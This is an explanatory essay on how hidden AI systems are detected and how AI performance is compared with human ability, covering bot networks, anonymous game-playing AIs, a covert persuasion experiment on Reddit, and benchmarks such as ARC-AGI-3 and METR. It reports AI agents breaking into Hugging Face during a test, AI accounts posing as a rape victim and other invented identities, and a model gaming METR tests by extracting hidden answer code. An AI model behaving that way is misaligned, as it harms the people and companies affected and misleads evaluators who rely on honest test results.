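Patterns across accounts can reveal automation that is not evident from any single account. In 2023 Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer of Indiana University described fox8, a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT. They found it because some accounts had accidentally posted the chatbot's stock refusals, with phrases such as "as an AI language model". The accounts also replied to and shared each other's posts, and promoted the same dubious websites. Text classifiers of the time could not reliably distinguish them from human accounts, but their coordination exposed them. Searching for accidental refusals finds only networks with careless operators, so the number of undetected networks is unknown.

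A more capable network might leave fewer traces. In a 2026 policy article in the journal *Science*, Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warn of "swarms" of AI personas that could join communities, adapt to them and create the appearance of widespread agreement. They want platforms to monitor continuously for unlikely coordination between accounts. Such monitoring produces false positives, because supporters of a football club, for example, also post the same thing in the same minute. Coordination shows only that the accounts may be under common control, and people in an office could run them without AI.

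*Proof of personhood* avoids guessing by asking account holders to prove they are people. An organisation checks each applicant once, for example by passport or in person, and issues a digital credential. In the more private designs, a website can confirm that a new user holds a valid credential and has not already used it to open an account there, without learning who the user is. This would make a network of a thousand accounts much harder to build, because it would need a thousand people.

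Credentials that prove an account belongs to a person require everyone to trust the organisation that issues them, and people without documents could be shut out. They also don't show whether that person wrote the posts, since the account's owner may ask an AI assistant to write every one. Whether those posts count as human or machine activity depends on how the terms are defined, so a technical check can't settle it.

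### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, it took longer to identify the AI agent that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, than to establish that an AI agent was responsible. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai report in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* that the intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that "an autonomous AI agent system" had broken in, but it did not yet know whose it was.

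OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents around 20 July, when the two companies first spoke about it, and said so publicly the next day. An OpenAI spokeswoman told Reuters that its account contained inaccuracies but did not specify them. OpenAI has since confirmed in a technical report that its models carried out the intrusion during an internal test.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts, from a talk OpenAI gave in August, how a routine request led to the source of the attack. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel certain credentials, the digital keys that give access to its systems. OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. Each company had half of the evidence, and nobody could name the source until they shared it.

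Attribution took about a week from the end of the intrusion, in a case involving one of the world's leading AI developers and a technically expert victim. A developer's logs help only if someone looks at them. Attribution might take far longer if the operator wanted to stay hidden, or if nobody had suffered enough harm to investigate.

### Finding a machine and finding a better one

None of these methods measures ability. A text classifier detects style, a watermark detector finds a pattern the developer inserted, and a credential shows who opened the account. If a language model wrote both a roofing contractor's home page and a new mathematical proof, a perfect detector would give them the same label. The rise in AI text from almost nothing to a quarter of the web shows that machines write a great deal, much of it on sites whose owners probably wanted acceptable text without paying for it.

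Hugging Face knew by 16 July that its intruder was a machine. Investigators can establish every step the agents took, but they can't tell whether the agents were better than human hackers without a human baseline for the same break-in, such as how long a good team would have needed.

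## Whether superior performance gives a hidden machine away

A machine that plays or argues much better than people do might arouse suspicion by its skill alone, even if nothing in its style or network traffic exposes it. If so, AI could not easily surpass people online without anyone noticing. Machines have competed against people from anonymous accounts several times since 2016, and whether their opponents noticed varied widely.

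### Master on the Go servers

On 29 December 2016 an unknown player called Master began beating professionals in fast games on the Go server Tygem. The professionals it beat included Park Jung-hwan and Iyama Yuta, then ranked third and fifth in the world, according to Gizmodo. By 4 January it had played 60 games on Tygem and a second server and lost none, though Gizmodo counts one as a tie.

Opponents suspected within days that Master was a machine because, according to Scientific American, it had appeared suddenly and won dozens of games in a row. Ke Jie, China's leading player, lost to it twice and wrote on 31 December that "computers now tell us humans are all wrong", as Quartz reports. Several Chinese news outlets claimed, without confirmation, that Master was a new version of AlphaGo and that both servers had signed confidentiality agreements with Google. Some of the suspicion may therefore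 have come from leaks rather than from the games.

According to China Daily's *Secret identity of Go 'master' revealed* (2017), Master's operator revealed himself just before the last game, against Gu Li, as Aja Huang, the DeepMind programmer who had placed AlphaGo's stones on the board in its 2016 match. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, confirmed the same day that Master was a new AlphaGo prototype. Ke Jie reacted by repeatedly saying "it's too strong", according to a fellow player's account in Fortune (2017).

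AlphaGo was an obvious suspect because it had beaten the Korean champion Lee Sedol nine months earlier. The Master case therefore shows that people can quickly attribute a superhuman performance to a machine when they already know such machines exist. If no program had ever beaten a professional, players might have spent longer looking for a teenage prodigy.

### What 60 wins in a row reveal

The *Elo system*, a rating method that began in chess, predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated *D* points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. For a 400-point lead, that is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. If there are no draws, this is also the chance of winning one game, so the chance of winning 60 independent games in a row is 0.909^60, or about 0.3%.

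| Lead in Elo points | Expected score | Chance of 60 straight wins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.64 | about 1 in 400 billion |
| 200 | 0.76 | about 1 in 14 million |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.3% |
| 600 | 0.97 | 15% |
| 800 | 0.99 | 55% |

If the best human player were 100 rating points stronger than the professionals Master faced, he would win ten games in a row only about 1% of the time, and 60 in a row practically never. Master's record suggests a lead well above 400 points, though only in fast games, in which people make more mistakes. Spectators could infer from the results that Master was far stronger than any known professional, but they needed to know about AlphaGo to conclude that it was probably a program.

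Statistical screening for computer help in chess uses the same idea. Chess programs are much stronger than any human, so a player who secretly copies their moves performs better than his rating predicts. Screeners such as the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compare a player's moves with a program's and calculate how likely an honest player of the same rating would be to match them that closely.

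Suppose honest players at some level choose the program's top-ranked move half the time, and a player at that level chooses it on 130 out of 200 moves. If the moves are independent, an honest player would match the program at least that often about once in 75,000 attempts. But as with text detectors, a website that screens enough people will still flag some honest ones. A cheat who takes help on only two or three decisive moves in a game is also hard to catch this way, just as a machine that makes deliberate mistakes is harder to spot in a Turing test.

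### AlphaStar and Cicero

Master was far stronger than the best humans. Two later systems performed within the human range, so their results gave opponents much less evidence that they were facing a machine.

DeepMind's AlphaStar played the strategy video game StarCraft II on its public ranking ladder in 2019. The game's publisher, Blizzard, told players beforehand that they might face it if they opted in, but kept its accounts secret. CGTN's *Where's AlphaStar?* (2019) describes how players went looking for it. By late July they were posting recordings of suspicious games on Reddit, where commenters picked out three accounts on the European server that seemed to play like an AI. Neither Blizzard nor DeepMind had named the accounts by then.

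These players examined how the accounts played because the rankings could not have identified AlphaStar. It finished above 99.8% of active players, according to Google DeepMind (2019), which means about one in 500 ranked as high or higher. The ladder also matches players of similar strength, so a strong newcomer soon meets opponents who can beat it. Even with a warning, players had to pool their recordings to find likely candidates.

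Meta's Cicero played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances in private messages and then move their armies. According to Meta, it played 40 games against 82 anonymous people in an online league between August and October 2022, and sent about 130 messages a game. Gizmodo reports that it scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

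Cicero's developers reported that no message during the games showed an opponent suspecting an AI. One player mentioned in a chat after a game that an account might be a bot, but this did not expose Cicero. According to USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), a later study found that Cicero won more through strategy than through communication.

Cicero's results did not make it conspicuous to its opponents either. It played 40 games against six humans each, so the 82 people met it about three times each on average. Suppose, for simplicity, that every game has one winner, that an average player wins one game in seven and that Cicero won two in seven. Over three games, an average player would win at least once 37% of the time, and Cicero 64%. An opponent who saw Cicero win once therefore learned very little, but Meta could see its advantage clearly from all 40 games.

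### Matches that everyone knew about

Everyone knew which player was the machine when IBM's Deep Blue played the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and when AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in March 2016. In those matches, much less evidence convinced the public that the machine was the better player. Deep Blue won its six-game match by 3½ to 2½, which corresponds to a lead of only about 60 Elo points. AlphaGo won four games out of five, which corresponds to a lead of about 240.

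Both leads are rough estimates from very few games. If AlphaGo and Lee had been equally strong, AlphaGo would still have had a 19% chance of winning at least four of the five games. A stranger who beat Lee 4–1 online would have looked like another strong professional. But AlphaGo's match was what GeekWire called a "widely publicized $1 million showdown", and people followed it on live video from a hotel in Seoul.

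Which date people remember also depends on public attention. AlphaGo had already beaten a professional, Fan Hui, in October 2015, but DeepMind held back the news until *Nature* published the company's paper on 27 January 2016, according to Wikipedia. For more than three months, hardly anyone outside DeepMind knew that a program could beat a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap.

A player can doubt who they are facing even when the match is announced as human against machine. Kasparov suspected that a human had helped Deep Blue in the second game, but IBM denied it.

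In these cases, a hidden machine's superiority was most visible when performances had a score, people could compare the scores, and someone was watching the whole record. Master met all three conditions. Each of Cicero's opponents saw too few of its games. A trading firm's profits are also a score, but outsiders may not see them. Most of what people do online, such as giving advice or arguing about politics, has no agreed score.

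### The Reddit experiment

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who change their minds award a *delta* to the commenter who persuaded them. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments there to see how many deltas the comments would earn.

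Their unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of reply, which they assigned to posts at random. For generic replies, the language models saw only the post. For personalised ones, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their recent activity. A version of GPT-4o trained on past delta-winning comments wrote the "community aligned" replies. For each post, the system drafted 16 replies and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. One of the 34 accounts then posted it, typically after about 15 minutes.

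The researchers compared the results with those of the forum's human commenters. The percentiles in the table are based on people who had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. Experts are those who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

| Comments | Share earning a delta | Percentile among users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 99th | 98th |
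| AI, generic | 17% | 98th | 96th |
| AI, community aligned | 9% | 88th | 75th |
| Human baseline | 3% | – | – |

The 3% baseline is easy to beat because it includes people who quickly wrote a sentence on their phones, so the comparison with experts is more informative. Personalisation made no clear difference, since the gap between 18% and 17% is well within the margin of error. Replies modelled on successful human comments did worst of the three types of reply but still beat most regular users.

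These figures could be too high. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but left the 583 that were later deleted out of their analysis. If people were more likely to delete a post after an argument that failed to persuade them, leaving those posts out would raise the AI's success rate. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, add that the study did not control for bots among the users, so the models may sometimes have been persuading other models.

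The AI accounts also made up experiences, posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Honest human commenters could not do this, so part of the AI's advantage may have come from lying. The experiment did not measure that effect separately.

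### Why nobody pointed to the machines

According to the draft, forum users never raised concerns during the experiment that AI might have written the comments. This is the researchers' own claim, however, and Reddit did remove 21 of the 34 accounts, although Alpert and Adams note that it is unclear when.

The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only because the researchers contacted them on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators told the community on 26 April. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), the source for these dates, analysed 1,532 of the experiment's comments. More than 93% disagreed with or corrected the other person in some way, and about three-quarters cited outside sources such as laws or research. Both figures are far above what earlier studies found for human commenters on the forum. But Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the comments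 and did not compare them with human replies in the same threads.

The accounts were unusually successful and had a recognisable style, but users saw the comments one at a time. Deltas give some measure of success, but they don't show how many attempts a commenter needed. The researchers had also divided the work among many accounts. The individual accounts with reported totals had between 6 and 12 deltas each, while the draft's human experts had at least 30. An account with 12 deltas therefore looked like a promising newcomer rather than a machine that could outperform almost everyone on the forum.

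### The ethical objections

Most of the criticism concerned consent. The researchers had broken the forum's ban on AI-generated comments and experimented on people who did not know they were taking part. In one prompt, they even told a model, falsely, that the users had given informed consent, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. Others worried that members would stop trusting that they were arguing with people, which would damage a forum that depends on good faith.

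The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that they had checked every comment for harm and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The university's ethics committee had advised them beforehand to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university later gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and Reddit threatened legal action. The researchers apologised, decided not to publish and stopped using the data.

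The persuasion figures come from a short draft by anonymous researchers that was never peer reviewed. The released comments are not labelled as generic, personalised or community aligned, so nobody outside the team can check the 18% figure.

### A comparison under controlled conditions

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment with consenting participants. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it in a text chat with a person or an AI, and rate it again. Participants did not know which they were talking to. The human persuaders ranged from randomly chosen members of the public to elite debaters, including four world champions. The elite debaters helped choose the topics, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

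The table gives the average change in people's ratings, in points, compared with a control group that chatted to an AI about something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

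The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but it did not significantly improve their results. None of the 275 people tested in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. In a separate study, AI persuaded people to give an extra 21p of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, compared with 7p for professional canvassers. Most of the change in political opinions had worn off when the researchers asked again five to ten months later, though the AI still had a small lead.

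The AI outperformed elite debaters, but a participant could hardly have noticed this from one chat, because opinions shift by very different amounts from person to person. If the shifts had a standard deviation of 20 points (an invented figure), a researcher would need about 300 chats with the AI and 300 with elite debaters to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues detected it because they collected nearly 19,000 conversations and knew who had conducted each one.

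The AI was also not well disguised. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while elite debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made it write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, participants rated it as more humanlike, but it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The researchers attribute most of its advantage to the number of factual claims it could fit into a conversation, which fell from about 37 to 12 under these limits.

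In a live chat, disguising the AI as a human typist removed its lead over the best people, though it was still about as persuasive as a coached debating champion. A disguised AI loses less of its advantage on a forum, where long comments are normal and nobody expects a reply within a second. The Zurich accounts waited about 15 minutes before posting comments with a median length of 226 words, and neither the delay nor the length would have looked strange to r/changemyview readers.

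## What benchmarks can reveal about AI passing human ability

Unlike the Reddit users, the people who run a benchmark see every answer and know which system gave it. But whether a score shows that AI has passed human ability depends on how they made the benchmark and which people they compared the AI with.

### What a benchmark needs

A benchmark can show that AI has passed human ability only if it has a human baseline from a stated group. Even similar benchmarks use very different groups. *VISTA* (2026), a paper about AI models that play visual games and solve visual puzzles, uses three human baselines, one from 486 members of the public, one from 106 people on Prolific, and one from 16 adults who all had at least a bachelor's degree.

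The people and the machine also need comparable conditions, including the same instructions, time limit, tools and number of attempts. If the machine can write and run programs during the test and the people cannot take notes, its score reflects the tools as well as the model.

A benchmark's tasks must be new to the machine. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that François Chollet co-founded, showed why with ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of puzzle games. It wrote a program that scores 100% on the published games by replaying recorded human games, without any reasoning. It can be harder to spot that a model has seen similar tasks before. The foundation's two earlier benchmarks used puzzles of coloured squares, with a number for each colour. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model used the correct numbers in its reasoning, although the instructions did not mention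 them or name the benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper, takes this as strong evidence that the model had seen many similar puzzles in training.

Answer keys must also be correct, because a perfect machine scores only 90% if a tenth of the key is wrong. Finally, there must be room above the human score. The 16 graduates got 95% on a set of mazes, and *VISTA* used 20 of those mazes. A machine that solved all 20 would beat the graduates by only one maze, which could easily be luck. A benchmark has reached *saturation* when the top scores are so high that it no longer separates systems.

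### How ARC-AGI-3 compares machines with people

ARC-AGI-3 meets most of these requirements unusually well. The foundation released it in March 2026 as a set of games that ordinary people find manageable and AI finds hard, in the spirit of Chollet's criterion for AGI. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but isn't told the rules or the goal. There are 25 public games and 110 private ones, and the foundation uses half of the private ones to test commercial models.

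To set the human baseline, the foundation invited 486 members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they completed. Ten people tried each game once, and the foundation kept only the games in which at least two people completed every level. On this basis it says that humans can solve 100% of the games, though a typical person may not be able to solve them all.

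The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. If an even number of people completed it, the baseline is the higher of the two middle values. Suppose four of the ten people complete a level, in 20, 24, 30 and 40 actions. The baseline is 30, and a machine that also takes 30 has done better than seven of the ten, because six failed and one took 40.

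A machine that takes *a* actions on a level with a baseline of *h* scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with *h*/*a* capped at 1.15. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and the total for a game cannot exceed 100%. A score of about 63% could come from finishing every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or from matching the baseline on levels worth 63% of the total and failing all the others.

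The best model at the launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Less than six months later, on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. That same day, it also scored 99.9% on the same games with a different *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions during a test.

### Two harnesses, two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using earlier work. The table shows Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort.

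| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better with the second harness and no reasoning effort than with the first harness and maximum effort. Many news reports compared its 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, but Sol had used the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's launch coverage made this mistake.

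OpenAI had complained about the foundation's harness in July. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol had to work out each game again after every move because the harness discarded its earlier reasoning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it could keep that reasoning and summarise its history. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but it already used both settings in its products.

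The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, since the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because it gives them all the same limited memory. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

A harness can help a model too much. Researchers at Duke University built one after seeing a few of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the model still scored 0% on another. The improvement came largely from the researchers' ingenuity with one kind of game, which the benchmark is not meant to measure.

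Whether Astra surpassed humans also depends on which humans it is compared with. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Astra played the private games, which are harder for people, so the average tester would probably have scored lower on them. If so, even Astra's score of 62.7% was above the average tester's, though it was well below the official baseline, which excludes people who fail.

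With the Provider Adapter, Astra also passed the official baseline. At maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* includes a statement from Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, that the model was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The benchmark specified both the task and the group of people used for comparison, and the testers announced the result on the day the model came out.

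Astra surpassed people only on the number of actions taken. Its best run cost $18,817, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game before bonuses. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals that are much simpler than those of the real world.

### Hard mathematics

FrontierMath is a collection of mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When its hardest part, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of 50 problems, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026). Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026). Epoch then declared Tier 4 saturated.

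The two figures come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which has 43 problems. The correction addressed errors in 42% of problems across all FrontierMath tiers. Even if Tier 4 had the same share of errors and the best model of 2025 had lost a correct answer to each one, its score without the errors would have been below 50%, so most of the rise was real.

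The benchmark measures human ability less clearly. Suppose each of 43 problems has a different specialist who can solve it, and every specialist can also solve two others. No individual would then solve more than three problems. A machine that solved 42 would be far ahead of every individual mathematician, but the 43 specialists together would solve all 43. To find out how realistic this is, someone would have to pay many leading mathematicians to attempt problems outside their fields.

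A year or so is also a short time for a benchmark designed to be extremely hard to remain useful. Once a model gets nearly every answer right, the next model cannot score noticeably higher, even if it is much better at mathematics.

### Tests that reject correct answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that developers long treated as a standard measure of coding ability. Each problem requires a change to real software, and automatic tests check the result. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

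That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the set. If the faulty tests rejected correct solutions to all of them, a machine that solved every problem in the set would score at most about 84%.

A rejected solution might be correct but differ from the one the test's author had in mind. Suppose a bug report asks for a program to refuse negative numbers, but the test requires a particular error message that isn't in the report. A programmer who writes a different, sensible message will fail, while a model trained on the original solution can pass by reproducing its message. The audit also found that leading models' training data included some of the problems, so a score above 84% might reflect memorisation rather than an improvement in programming ability.

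Adding a human baseline would not have solved this problem. People would also have lost marks for correct work and, unlike the models, had not seen the solutions beforehand, so the comparison could have shown AI surpassing people when it had not.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures progress by models' *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long those tasks take skilled humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, put o3's horizon at around 110 minutes, and found that the horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

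METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. To measure task length, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who complete the task. METR then runs the model six times on every task and finds the horizon by fitting a curve that relates the model's chance of success to task length.

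The curve is a *logistic* one, in which the chance of success falls as the logarithm of the task length rises. It has the form

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*b*)

where *t* is the length of the task, *H* is the horizon and *b* controls how steeply the curve falls. With a horizon of 4 hours and *b* equal to 1, the model would succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

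These percentages are averages, and results vary a lot from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also does not measure how long the model works, since models are usually several times faster than people at tasks they complete.

METR's times come from people who are new to the task, and someone who already knows the software would usually be quicker. A model with a two-hour horizon is therefore comparable to a new contractor on a well-defined programming task, and may be much less useful to an experienced team.

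A time horizon does not by itself show whether a model is better than people at the tasks tested. A model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take people 16 hours. METR bases those task lengths only on the times of people who succeeded, so the horizon does not include a human success rate to compare with the model's.

### Why METR's measurements became unreliable

In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people that long. When a model succeeds at most of the shorter tasks, its estimated horizon depends heavily on how it does on the few long ones, so a badly written instruction in one of them could shift the result considerably.

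The lengths of these tasks are uncertain too. According to METR's *Time horizon 1.1* (2026), 31 of the 228 tasks take at least eight hours, but METR had measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, so the figures from January are not final.

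The choice of tasks strongly affects the results. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, although the model had not changed. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty.

Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. Among tasks that take people between about two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Both are tenfold increases, so progress need not be steady even when the horizon doubles at a steady rate.

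Some models cheat on benchmarks. METR (2026) found that its measurement for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to exploit the tests. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

Real work is messier than METR's tasks, most of which a program can mark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam cites data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He argues that the tasks models can complete in real research are much shorter than METR's chart suggests, and that the gap is growing. METR also warns against reading the chart as a forecast of which jobs AI could automate. It reports that models do worse on messier tasks, and worse still when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

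### The cost of building tests late

AI keeps improving while a benchmark is being built. Suppose the best model has a horizon of 16 hours when a team starts work on a longer set of tasks, and the set takes a year to build. If the horizon doubles every four months, it doubles three times in that year and so grows eightfold, to 128 hours. The table also gives the result for two other doubling times that METR has estimated.

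| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Horizon when the tasks are ready |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | about 53 hours |
| 4 months | 8 times | 128 hours |
| 89 days | 17 times | about 275 hours |

In the middle row, a set with tasks of up to 100 hours would be out of date before anyone used it. To stay useful for another year, it would need tasks of more than 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* similarly argues that nobody can predict the benchmark scores of much later systems, because benchmarks hard enough to challenge them do not exist yet.

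Human baselines become very expensive at these lengths. To time three people on each of 20 tasks of 128 hours, a team would pay for 7,680 hours of skilled work, which is about four years for one person. Timing someone on a 1,000-hour task takes six months even with an unlimited budget, and the horizon would nearly triple in that time. The team can avoid the wait by asking experts to estimate the time, but then it no longer has a measured baseline.

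METR went more than six months between the notice in May and its next update. That update appeared on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the earlier tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At a doubling time of four months, horizons would have roughly tripled in that time.

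The delay need not be permanent, because testers can later run new tasks on old models to work out when AI reached a certain level. This works only if the old models still exist and still work with the testers' software. When METR changed its tasks in January, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer available to the public. Developers could help later researchers work out when AI passed human ability by keeping their old models.

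### Manheim's argument

Longer tasks will not help show whether AI has passed human ability if nobody can mark them. David Manheim argues in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that people will often be unable to tell when AI becomes far better than the best humans, because testers mark its answers against those of human experts.

He imagines someone in 1970 who evaluates chess programs by asking grandmasters to grade their moves. The method would have worked for decades, since the grandmasters were better than the programs. By the late 1990s it would have started to fail, because the move a grandmaster prefers is not always the one that wins. Ten years later, all the programs were better than the graders, and the grades would have been meaningless.

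The same problem could arise in medicine. In an invented example, 40 of 100 patients have cancer, but the best doctors can see it on only 32 of the scans. Their judgements become the answer key. Machine A identifies all 40 cancers. Machine B finds 30 of the 32 that the doctors saw and none of the others. Neither machine gives false alarms.

| | Agreement with the doctors | Agreement with the truth |
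|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 92% | 100% |
| Machine B | 98% | 90% |
| Doctors | 100% | 92% |

Machine A scores worst of the three against the doctors' key, and the eight extra cancers it finds look like mistakes. A developer who used this key to choose between the two machines would discard the better one, and training Machine A to agree with the key would make that machine worse.

Manheim notes that models already get perfect scores in some of the hardest mathematics and programming contests, as the best people do. These contests cannot show whether two competitors with perfect scores are equally good or one is far better. Harder problems would help, as long as someone can check the answers.

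Manheim's argument is stronger for some levels of human ability than for others. Experts can mark answers at the level of the median person because they are well above that level themselves. Marking becomes difficult near the level of the best experts, and harder beyond it. A benchmark with a human-made answer key can therefore show that AI has passed ordinary people, but it may fail to show that AI has passed everyone.

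### Ways of scoring work above the human level

Testers can sometimes avoid human answer keys. Manheim himself mentions most of the ways to do this, so the disagreement is mainly about how many abilities they cover.

In mathematics, a computer program can check every step of a proof written in a suitable formal language. Checking a proof this way doesn't require understanding it or being able to find it. If AI proves a long list of theorems that mathematicians tried and failed to prove, people will know that it has surpassed mathematicians at proving theorems. They will still have to make sure that each formal statement means what they intended, and judge for themselves whether the theorem is interesting.

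Contests can also show when AI passed people and how far it has gone since then. Chess programs, for example, earn ratings far above the human range by playing each other. If one program is rated 200 Elo points above the best human, a second 200 above the first and a third 200 above the second, the third should score about 97% against the human, even if they never meet. By this measure, according to Manheim, chess programs became far better than the best grandmasters only about ten years after Deep Blue. The method works only for activities in which one side can win.

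Testers can also score forecasts without an expert, by checking them against what happens. A common measure is the *Brier score*, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a group of events each have an 80% chance of happening. A machine that always forecasts 80% will average 0.16, while a person who always forecasts 70% will average 0.17. The difference is small, so a tester would need about 500 independent events to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the events are ten years away, the tester will have to wait ten years to score the forecasts.

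Physical outcomes work in much the same way. Manheim says that self-driving cars are already superhumanly safe because they have fewer accidents, which people can judge without a driving expert. But the cars obey speed limits, so their current record can't show whether they might remain safer than people at much higher speeds. The record establishes that AI has passed people at one version of the task, but gives little indication of how much better it could be.

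In the cancer example, doctors could check Machine A's eight extra cases a year later, when some of those patients would have cancers that anyone could see. Manheim doubts that anyone would bother. This seems too pessimistic for a disease as serious as cancer, since hospitals keep the scans and researchers regularly compare old records with later diagnoses. A doctor who remembered the machine's warning would also have a good reason to check.

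Treatment is a harder case. If the machine recommends a drug that doctors consider dangerous, they will refuse to prescribe it and never see whether it would have worked. A randomised trial could settle the question by giving the drug to half of a group of patients, but an ethics committee would have to approve it, and its members would probably agree with the doctors. The machine might first have to earn their trust by being right about less dangerous treatments.

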